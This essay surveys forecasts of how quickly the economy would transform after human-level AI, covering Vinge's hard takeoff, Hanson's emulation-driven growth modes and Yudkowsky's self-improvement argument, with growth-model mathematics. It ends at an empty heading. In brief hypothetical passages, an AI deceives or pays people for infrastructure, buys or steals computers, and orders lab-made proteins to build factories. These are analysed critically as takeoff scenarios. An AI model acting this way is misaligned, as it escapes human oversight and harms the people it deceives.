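# How fast the economy would change after human-level AI: an afternoon, months, years or decades

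## What it means for a transition to be fast

Economists, computer scientists and futurists have long disagreed about how quickly the economy would change once machines could do the mental work that people do, with answers ranging from hours to decades. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the whole change might take an afternoon. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects growth to accelerate over a few years until the economy doubles every few weeks or months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec described a change that would take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as earlier technologies did.

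Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay, at similar or lower cost. The cost matters because a machine that matched a good accountant but cost fifty times an accountant's salary would change accountancy little. The definition leaves out manual work, so a human-level AI may be able to explain how to wire a house without being able to do the wiring.

One possible route to such a machine is an emulation, or "em", a computer model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson sketched the method in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record the location and type of each part of each neuron, model how every type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a computer. They could do this without understanding how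 the brain produces thought. Hanson guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars to develop, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

### Doubling times and transition length

An economy's doubling time is how long its output takes to double. At a steady yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). For small rates, it is approximately 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, output would double in about 23 years.

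| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Output after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 1.16 times the start |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 1.26 times |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 3.7 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 32 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times the start | about a billion billion times |

The 15-year row is Hanson's figure for the industrial era. It fits the boom that ended in the 1970s better than the present, but the difference hardly matters here because a monthly doubling is at least 180 times faster than either rate. The 30% row is the threshold for "explosive" growth in Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). No economy on one planet could keep up the last row's monthly doublings for five years.

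The length of a transition is the time from the first clear break with past growth until the economy reaches its new growth rate. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries and led to an economy that doubled about every 15 years. The transition to farming took a few millennia and led to an economy that doubled about every 900 years. In both cases, the transition lasted much longer than a single doubling of the economy that followed.

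Hanson's forecast also separates the new growth rate from the length of the transition. In IEEE Spectrum, he puts the new doubling time between a week and a month, but the economy takes about three years from the first noticeable departure from the old trend to reach annual doubling, and might then grow a millionfold within two more years. An earlier calculation in his *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a six-year transition. So "months" in Hanson's case describes the economy after the transition. Other people who say that AI will transform the economy in months mean the transition itself, which is a much stronger claim because it would leave far less time to react.

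Vinge's terms describe the transition itself. A hard takeoff finishes in a very short time, perhaps under 100 hours, without obvious warning. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may never agree on when it began or ended. The terms have since been used more loosely. The reference page on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place, calls a takeoff "hard" if it takes minutes to months and "soft" if it takes years or decades. Its definitions cover the time from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and don't mention output. By that standard Hanson's transition is soft, even though it ends in an economy that doubles in less than a month.

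### Four things that move at different speeds

What AI can do, how widely people use it, how much the economy produces and how people live are separate things, and any one of them can change while the others barely do.

Even AI capability alone depends on some things that improve faster than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates progress in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Training a new model involves the shortest delays and building a new chip factory the longest, so software could improve much faster than the other two for a while, running on existing chips.

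Use lags behind capability for different reasons. Narayanan divides the path from capability to use into stages and gives an example of each. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters, and extreme personalization belongs to the last stage, adaptation. A company can buy the code editor in a week. Reorganising the company around it takes longer because budgets, contracts and people's careers get in the way.

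Output then depends on the use of AI and on how quickly anyone can build the machines and power stations the new work needs. Living standards can fall even as output rises. In Hanson's economy of emulations, total wealth rises very fast, but the number of emulations rises even faster, so wealth per mind falls.

Vinge's estimate of hours refers to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, while Hanson's estimate of years refers to changes in economic output, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A machine could go from human level to far beyond it over a weekend, and the world economy could still grow at an annual rate of about 3% that quarter.

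### Doublings that get shorter

Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays fixed. An economy that is doubling every month in January is still doubling every month in December, and its output never becomes infinite.

From the year 0 to 1975, world output generally took less and less time to double. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Growth then slowed. One doubling took 20 years, and the next was taking longer than 20 when the essay appeared.

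In an essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman used a toy economy to show why growth could speed up. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, because everyone can use the same idea at once, so output rises to 4. In the second generation, reinvestment is therefore four times as large, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Output grows ninefold in the second generation, compared with fourfold in the first.

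Suppose the economy's first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The tenth doubling then takes about 17 hours, and the twentieth about a minute. The times add up as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, a sum that never passes 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

The general formula is dY/dt = aY^(1+b), where Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, and each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before it; the halving example is the case b = 1. Smith and Moore set the solution as a calculus exercise for the Mathematical Association of America. Separate the variables, integrate, and the result is

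Y = 1 / [ab(T − t)]^(1/b)

where T is a fixed date that depends on a, b and the starting level of output. As t approaches T the bracket shrinks to zero and Y goes to infinity.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The best-fitting value of b was about 0.55, which makes each doubling roughly 68% as long as the last. The median date for infinite output was 2047. The model fits the rough data for the full twelve thousand years well, but it fits recent decades poorly, because growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

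A similar prediction has already failed, which is a reason to be suspicious of the date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to nearly 2,000 years of human population, and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the precision was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The curve was serious, though, and one historian told Gibbs that its projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Yet the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, because people had begun to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for. The curve kept matching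 the population totals for about 25 years after that peak.

The same change may explain why economic growth stopped accelerating. According to Davidson, for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. From about 1880 richer societies had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and workers, extra output could pay for more of them, and the cycle could resume. This is the main reason to take seriously the idea that AI could make growth accelerate again, and it depends on how completely AI can replace people.

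Even with the loop restored, no real economy would reach T. In the equation, growth is continuous and every gain feeds back at once, but real machines take time to build and ideas take time to spread. Roodman says the approximation may be good enough at 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour. If the economy doubled in a minute, there would be no time to build a factory during the doubling. The equation also has people saving and investing by the same rule however much the world changes.

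Energy sets a harder limit, because the Earth receives a limited amount from the Sun and from its own interior. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grew rapidly, exhausted them and collapsed to nothing. Expanding into space would help only for a time, since the reachable volume grows at most with the cube of travel time.

These objections rule out infinite output, but they are much weaker against a thousandfold or a millionfold increase. Roodman grants that output could still become "stupendously big" before any of the limits took hold. How big output becomes, and how soon, depends on how long the delays are.

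### Senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a point like T is called a singularity, but hardly anyone who writes about a technological singularity means that. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) listed nine senses of the phrase and noted that few people, if any, find the one in which progress becomes infinite plausible. He also complained that the word had led readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assumed its advocates were predicting an infinity.

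The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". His argument is the same whether a round of improvement takes an hour or ten years, so it doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be.

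In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence and emphasized its consequence for human understanding. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, people must discard their models of the world and can say little about what comes next.

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a jump in the economy's growth rate, from one fairly steady pace to another perhaps 60 to 250 times as fast, like the jumps that came with farming and industry. Growth stays finite, and Hanson thinks we can know something about the economy after the jump. He forecasts its wages, rents and interest rates.

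These ideas are harder to combine than popular accounts suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that extending today's trend in computing smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge and Good. Vinge holds that nobody can predict that far ahead, and Good that progress should by then be faster than the trend.

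Vinge and Hanson disagree even about what would trigger the change. Vinge thinks it requires superhuman intelligence, and that without it the world would just get more new technology than it ever properly absorbed. Hanson thinks machines about as capable as people would be enough, because factories can produce such workers far faster than families and schools can.

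## An afternoon: Vinge's hard takeoff

Vinge described the speed of the change in several ways. In the 1993 essay, he expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Later in the essay, he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. His picture of change within hours came from Greg Bear's 1983 story "Blood Music", in which, according to the SF Encyclopedia, biological technology very rapidly turns people into something posthuman. Bear's intelligent cells can multiply by themselves, so he didn't need to explain where the factories would come from.

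Vinge thought the event that set off the takeoff might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He imagined them adjusting a few settings in a program that had never done anything interesting, and finding that this time it did. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes the two weeks of open debate that followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. There Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" first, arising from huge numbers of small networked processors. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people would never learn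 to manage very complex software. He considered the gentler routes, in which people grow smarter along with their machines, less likely than either.

His runner-up rested on a half-joking law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It supposes that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware it runs on, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount. Vinge also said it would count against this outcome if engineers started to build their most powerful systems by unpredictable methods closer to biology than to ordinary programming. They now do, since the leading AI systems are neural networks, which their makers train on data and can't fully predict. This bears on whether superhuman machines will come, but hardly at all on how fast things would move once they did.

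The figure of 100 hours comes from a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, in which Vinge (2005) called the hard takeoff plausible and perhaps even likely. The afternoon comes from a March 2008 conversation with the technologist David Orban, who published it after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024). Vinge says there that a superhuman intelligence with a network to run on might improve itself so quickly that the change "would happen in an afternoon". He immediately adds that he can imagine this but isn't predicting it. Most of his friends who discussed the subject thought it terribly unlikely. He had ranked the hard takeoff first in 1998, so by 2008 he was either less confident or more careful.

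### Thinking faster than evolution

Vinge's main argument starts with how animals solve problems. A species adapts mostly through natural selection. Some members are born slightly different, some survive and others die, and the population slowly changes. Each trial happens in the real world and takes at least part of a lifetime, but people can run trials in their heads. A hunter can imagine three ways to approach a herd, reject two, and try the third that morning. Vinge estimated that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.

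Computers may one day run such imagined trials much faster than brains can. A mind running on computers might then outpace people by as much as people outpaced evolution, and it could use that speed to design a better mind even sooner. Vinge told Orban that even Stone Age hunters must have looked "preternaturally fast" to the animals around them.

At a thousand times the normal pace, five hours would hold about seven months of ordinary progress, and 100 hours would hold about eleven years. That would be astonishing, but most people have lived through eleven years of progress without thinking that the human era had ended. At ten thousand times the pace, 100 hours would hold more than a century. So the argument requires either a far bigger ratio than the one Vinge gave for people and evolution, or a series of improvements in which each mind quickly builds a faster one. Vinge assumed the series,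 but the comparison with animals doesn't support it, because people never rebuilt their own brains.

Speed may also be the wrong thing to measure. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life.

Imagined trials are also only as accurate as the knowledge behind them. A chess program can test a move without a board because the rules of chess are fully known, but nobody knows all the rules for what a new drug does in a human body, so somebody has to give it to patients and wait. Better thinking could reduce the number of such tests, perhaps by a lot, but it wouldn't make a six-month test finish in a day. The philosopher Max More objected in the 1998 exchange that even a superfast intelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Vinge replied by referring back to his comparison with evolution,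 and added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer".

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, attacked the comparison more directly. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors that do the thinking, whether brains or chips, get faster. He objected that growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the growth rate.

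The first point shows that something other than the speed of thought drove past growth, probably the rising number of people having ideas and passing them on. It doesn't show whether faster thought would also speed up growth.

The second is weaker than it looks. The computers of 1998 did calculations for people, who still chose the problems and worked out what the answers meant. If calculation takes up a tenth of an engineer's week, even an infinitely fast computer can save only that tenth. The record of fast calculators is therefore little guide to the effects of a machine that could do the engineer's whole job. Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, gave a similar answer, suggesting that computers might matter only above some threshold, since their total power was still tiny compared with that of all human brains.

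Hanson's answer to Finney was harder to rebut. If machines came to do most of the world's thinking and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, the amount of thinking would double about every two years. That would be revolutionary for the economy, but it would take far longer than an afternoon. For the change to take hours instead of years, the growth of computing power would have to accelerate sharply, and Vinge gave no calculation to show that it would.

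Vinge wrote to the list that his basic claim was only that superhuman intelligence was plausible and would make progress harder to understand. He described hard and soft takeoffs as scenarios to think with. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed that he wouldn't defend. The complaint seems fair, since neither the essay nor the talk nor the interview explains why the figure should be 100 hours rather than 100 days.

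### The Slammer worm

Vinge's second argument has better data behind it. Slammer was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, and it spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 machines altogether. Vinge remembered it as slower, reaching nearly every machine it could infect "within about 20 minutes".

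The worm spread this fast because it was small. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses without waiting for replies. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to contact each target and wait for an answer before sending itself, and the number of machines it infected took about 37 minutes to double.

Part of the analogy holds up well. Network operators began to block Slammer's traffic within the hour, but by then it had infected nearly every computer it could. If a dangerous program spread the same way, people would be able to respond only after most of the spread had happened.

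The ten minutes were only the last stage of a process that began six months earlier, when someone found the flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft released a repair. Someone else then wrote the worm and made two mistakes in the part that chose random addresses, and all 75,000 or more copies carried them. Slammer could multiply very quickly but couldn't learn, and a takeoff requires a program that improves as it spreads.

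Slammer's growth also slowed almost at once, because its copies clogged the connections they all needed and kept targeting machines that were already infected. At its first-minute pace, a single infected machine would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the spread took longer. The worm didn't have to build anything, since every machine it used was already switched on and connected.

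A modern AI model is far larger. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit connection, the kind a good server had in 2003, and about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit one. So a model could spread between well-connected data centres within an afternoon, if it found enough machines with the right chips and could take them over or pay for them.

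Vinge expected such machines to be available because he thought software would be the hard part and would take many false starts. By the time someone succeeded, hardware would be well past what a human-level mind needed, so there would already be spare capacity. This is the best support in his writing for a takeoff within an afternoon. A program as good as a skilled researcher could become ten thousand researchers in a day if there were enough chips to run them. But the copies would be no smarter than the original, and they would all have to wait for the same laboratories.

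Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who also commented in 1998, objected on physical grounds. He wrote that any singularity disappears once the equation includes a "simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. A resistive term represents something like friction, a force that grows as things speed up and eventually stops the acceleration.

Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but a resistive term can leave the suddenness intact. Let Y be some measure of what the machines can do, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

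dY/dt = Y² − Y³/1000

with time in years. Without the last term, Y would become infinite after exactly one year. With it, Y can never pass 1,000. It takes almost eleven months to reach 10 and then a little over five weeks to go from 10 to 500. Anyone living through those five weeks would take little comfort from the ceiling. What matters is whether the resistance sets in early or late, and an equation can't settle that.

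Benford also made a more practical point, that minds that race ahead would still need electricity, spare parts and protection from angry people, and would have to deal with everyone else to get physical power. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have "their own infrastructure". He didn't explain how they would get it so soon, which is most of the difficulty. On its first afternoon, a mind that exists only as software would depend on power stations that people run and chips that people made. It might persuade, pay or deceive people to get what it needs built, but building it would still take time.

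### Machines that improve themselves

Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff depends less on animals or worms. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated at length, in a series of blog posts, whether generally intelligent AIs could rapidly increase their own abilities. Yudkowsky (2008) explained his view in *Hard Takeoff* with an example about bonds. If an investor spends the interest, it stays the same every year, so total earnings grow linearly (y = mt). If the investor reinvests the interest in more bonds, earnings grow exponentially (dy/dt = my).

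Human research is already a little like the second case, since better tools help people make better tools, but the brains that do the research stay the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would improve the researcher as well as the tools. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either fizzle out, because each improvement fails to lead to another, or run away. He thought a steady climb at a pace comfortable for people was unlikely, because it would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

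Some readers weren't persuaded. One pointed out that m in the equation can have any value. The quantity doubles every seven years if m is 0.1 a year, and every 17 hours if m is 1 a day. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out six months when he had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers.

Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a narrow band within an enormous range of possible speeds, so an AI's progress would most likely be either too slow to notice or too fast to follow. That argument depends on the speed being drawn at random from the whole range, but AI starts out inside the band, because people design it, make its chips and decide when to train the next version. One of the readers said much the same at the time. A takeoff could eventually leave the band, but only after a period of progress on human timescales.

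Another reader guessed that an AI's mind would consist mostly of learned connections and a small amount of code that was already well optimized. That describes today's systems quite well. Such an AI can't become more intelligent overnight just by editing its code. Some improvements, such as better tools or better use of the same model, can come quickly, but large improvements in the model itself have so far usually required more training, which takes weeks or months for the biggest models.

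In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the question as one about returns, meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

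Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to watch the instruments and shut it down. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of atomic fragments. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The same k therefore gave growth more than a thousand times as fast when the wait between generations was shorter. If each round of improvement takes a time τ and multiplies ability by k, then

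doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln k

If each round of improvement doubles an AI's ability, that ability doubles every hour when a round takes an hour, but only every three years when each round needs a chip factory that takes three years to build. A takeoff in an afternoon needs high returns and very short rounds, and both must last long enough for the AI's ability to grow substantially.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In the "fizzle", each further gain is exponentially harder to achieve, and life goes on much as before. In the "combustion", k stays just above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and the world economy eventually doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. He said this was roughly Hanson's view. In the "explosion", an AI improves itself in short rounds, without needing to wait for new factories.

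His evidence for the explosion came from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence don't seem to get exponentially harder, at least for evolution. People have since achieved everything from farming to computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains. This is decent evidence that intelligence can improve a long way, but much weaker evidence about how fast, because each of those evolutionary steps took hundreds of thousands of years or more.

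He also sketched how an intelligence explosion might reach the physical world. The AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computers. By the time those gains run out, it is clever enough to predict how proteins fold. It emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and has the factories build better processors.

The only firm duration in the sketch is the laboratories' delivery time, which is 72 hours for some of the fastest. A single order would take up almost three-quarters of Vinge's 100 hours, and a second would exceed them. Predicting protein shapes, one of the steps in the sketch, has turned out to need much less intelligence than Yudkowsky supposed. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialized program with no general intelligence, predicted the shapes of many proteins well enough for biologists to rely on it.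 Molecular factories didn't follow. That doesn't prove that a far more capable mind couldn't build them, but building a machine out of proteins takes more than knowing their shapes.

On the mailing list in 1998, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity to come between one hour and one year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his later view as a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, but not decades. The long end of that range overlaps with what Vinge called a soft takeoff. Vinge's afternoon is the extreme case of Yudkowsky's argument, which could be largely right even if takeoff takes longer than that.

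### Why Vinge hoped for a slow one

Vinge, who did much to make the hard takeoff famous, called it a "Very Bad Thing" in the 2005 talk. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, with so little warning that rational planning might be impossible. He thought it might begin as the side effect of a harmless experiment or as an accidental marketing success, but the worst beginning he could think of was an arms race.

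Vinge had sketched that case in 1998. Two countries run secret military programs, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race they take enormous risks. Vinge thought this "might be a real extinction event", and counted a hard takeoff during an arms race among the few really deadly possibilities.

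Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he didn't think governments could get one by banning research. He argued that any advance in automation was so valuable to armies and companies that a ban would only ensure somebody else made it first. He preferred to work on what he called intelligence amplification, which meant connecting people and computers so closely that the people became more capable too. He admitted that this might not slow anything down, but thought it could let researchers keep up with events and perhaps steer them.

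His friend Mike Gannis thought this was a mistake. Gannis said that millions of years of violent evolution had shaped people's minds, and that a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive than a person with superhuman powers. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. He proposed keeping the research public and spreading its benefits as widely as possible, so that no small group would get far ahead.

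A takeoff that lasted 100 hours and came without warning would leave no time to make anybody smarter, so amplifying human intelligence can help only if it happens first or if the takeoff is slower than Vinge feared. Some years after talking to Orban, Vinge told the interviewer Richard Marshall that his opinions had changed little. He thought a soft takeoff was plausible if people and the internet together grew into something superhuman. He said the other routes might lead to either a hard or a soft takeoff, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race.

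## Months: Hanson's economy of emulated workers

Hanson shows how he got his figures of weeks and months, which Vinge never did for his figure of hours. Hanson starts with estimates of how fast the human economy has grown over two million years, finds a pattern in them, and works out what would happen if the pattern held once more.

### Three growth modes

Hanson divides this history into three eras, which he calls growth modes. In each, the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate and then switched fairly quickly to a much faster one.

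| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 225,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60 times |

Hanson's method for the foraging row is simple: he treats population growth as economic growth, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Our ancestors numbered perhaps 10,000 two million years ago and about 4 million when farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years.

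Each earlier switch took less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took over in a few millennia, while the foraging economy had doubled every 225,000 years. Industry took over in a few centuries, while the farming economy had doubled every 900 years. Today's economy doubles in 15 years, so the next switch will take less than that if it follows the same rule. The Industrial Revolution lasted roughly a third of a farming-era doubling, which would now be five years. The switch to farming lasted only one or two percent of a foraging-era doubling, which would now be about three months. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson based his main forecast on the Industrial Revolution and added only that a change like the switch to farming would be "even more sudden".

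A new mode can seem to appear suddenly because it starts so small. A new kind of business that made up a millionth of the world economy and doubled every month would still be less than half a percent of the total after a year. Eight months later it would be as big as the rest of the economy.

The simplest explanation in Hanson's growth paper for why nobody grew that fast earlier is that a growth mode may be unable to start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

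### Where the weeks come from

Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. But in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson put the next doubling time at a week to a month, and he didn't explain the difference. He probably started from 6.3 years instead of 15, since that is the industrial doubling time he got by fitting the data in the 2000 revision of his growth paper.

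Hanson combined the modes with a formula that economists use for things that can partly replace each other. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode, and when a is close to zero the switch is very slow. The best fit put a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson interprets this to mean that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas farming and industry helped each other. On this reading the Industrial Revolution isn't over. The economy was only partway through it when it reached a 15-year doubling time, and the industrial mode would not overtake the older one until 2020.

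Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives 38 days, and dividing it by 250 gives 9 days, which is close to "a week to a month". If Hanson got his range this way, he mixed two estimates, because the factor of 60 comes from comparing 900 years with 15. Comparing 909 years with 6.3 gives a factor of 144, and the next doubling time is then 9 to 16 days, as in the 2000 paper.

The 6.3-year figure also fits recent growth poorly. When the two modes are equal, the formula puts the growth rate halfway between theirs, so by 2020 the economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years. Instead, growth has slowed, and the economy now takes about 23 years to double. A speed-up of 60 to 250 times from that rate would give a doubling time of one to five months.

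Hanson also tried a simple sum of exponential curves. He needed four, including an odd one that doubled every 58 years and became the largest in 1730. The sum fitted almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the sum was better at predicting growth over the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold, while the sum predicted 35-fold and the preferred model predicted 22-fold.

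With four curves, some of the past jumps are much smaller, so the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years, and the data are not enough to narrow that range. Hanson's earliest public version of the idea, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a similar range of one month to four years. He later narrowed it by choosing a model, but the original range still looks like the fairer summary of the evidence.

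### The timetable

In the 2008 forecast, the economy is doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable break, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, or an average of one every five weeks over the two years. The economy starts those two years at only one doubling a year, so if the pace rises evenly, it has to reach 19 doublings a year by the end, or one every 19 days. The millionfold figure is therefore consistent with a final doubling time of a week to a month.

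In the 2000 paper's simulated transition, the new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. At today's pace, that would be a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%, which people could mistake for a slightly better year. Within six years, the simulated economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the previous two million years. People living through the transition would therefore have much less than six years of clear warning.

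Hanson's published article opens by saying that he expects such a change, but in the last draft he sent the editors, he wrote only that it "may" come. He complained on his blog that the printed version put it "a bit too boldly".

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of life in an economy of emulations, Hanson settled on an economy that doubles every month. The book allows roughly five years for the transition, and in a talk about it he said "ten years or less". In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he forecast a transition of roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries, after which the economy would double every few months or faster. Over the years he has come to forecast slower change, although even the slowest would be far faster than any in recorded history.

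Hanson doesn't expect the monthly doublings to last. Past growth modes ended after about seven to ten doublings, and ten monthly doublings take less than a year. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he therefore estimates that the whole era would last a year or two of clock time before something else replaces it, though fast emulations might experience that as millennia.

### Workers who can be copied

The pattern in the data doesn't explain what would make an economy double in a month, so Hanson looked for a cause by elimination. Improving one part of a system helps the whole less and less as that part gets better, so a breakthrough in a small sector can't do much for the whole economy. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which would make factories much cheaper, but manufacturing made up less than 10% of the American economy in 2008. Wages took about two-thirds of all income in rich countries,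 so only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour would have a big enough effect.

In a standard growth formula where capital earns a third of income and workers earn the rest, doubling machines and buildings alone raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) is 1.26), while doubling the workers as well doubles output. Companies can order more machines, but engineers take more than twenty years to raise and school. An emulated engineer would be both a worker and a piece of equipment. Once somebody has trained one, a company could add a thousand copies for the price of the computers to run them. The economy could then use its output to make more of nearly everything production needs except land and raw materials.

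In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave three reasons why growth would speed up. One was that producing workers as quickly as employers want them "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". That alone would shorten the economy's doubling time from 15 years to about four to eight years.

Computing has also become cheaper much faster than the economy has grown. If its price halves every two years, an employer with a fixed budget can double its number of emulations every two years. The workforce would then grow about as fast as computing power per dollar, and faster if employers spent more.

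The remaining reason is a feedback loop. A faster-growing economy buys more computers and spends more on improving them, so computer prices fall even faster and the workforce grows even faster.

The first two effects lead to doublings every few years, or perhaps every year or two. Doubling in weeks would require very strong feedback, and Hanson's article doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is. An earlier formal model of his gave a more modest result. A reader's comment on Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* pointed out that output in that model grows at 4.3% a year without machine intelligence and at 45% with it, which means a doubling every 18 months. Hanson thought the parameters for such models were open enough to allow much faster growth too. The mechanism gives a good reason to expect a large acceleration, but the figure of a month depends mostly on the historical pattern.

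### The plateau

Machines have replaced human work for two centuries without causing explosive economic growth, so Hanson needed to explain why the next machines would be different. He compared jobs to a landscape with the sea rising around it. The tasks machines do best are already underwater, while those people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground. As machines get cheaper or more capable, the water rises and covers a little more land.

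So far, machines have mostly raised the value of the work left to people. Mass-produced cars put saddle makers out of business, but they made good car designers far more valuable because each design sold in huge numbers.

Hanson expects most of the remaining land to be a wide, flat plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines are emulations. The water could rise for years without reaching the plateau, and then one small further rise would cover nearly all of it. A copied brain has about the same relative strengths across tasks as the person it came from, so if emulations are cheap enough to replace accountants, they are probably nearly cheap enough to replace lawyers, planners and programmers.

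Some invented prices illustrate how quickly emulations might replace human workers. An emulation that costs $200 an hour to run would replace a few highly paid specialists. At $20 an hour it would undercut most office workers in rich countries. The cost would fall from $200 to $20 in a little over three years if it halved every year, or in nearly seven if it halved every two years. Hanson forecasts a transition about that long.

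### How much can three eras prove?

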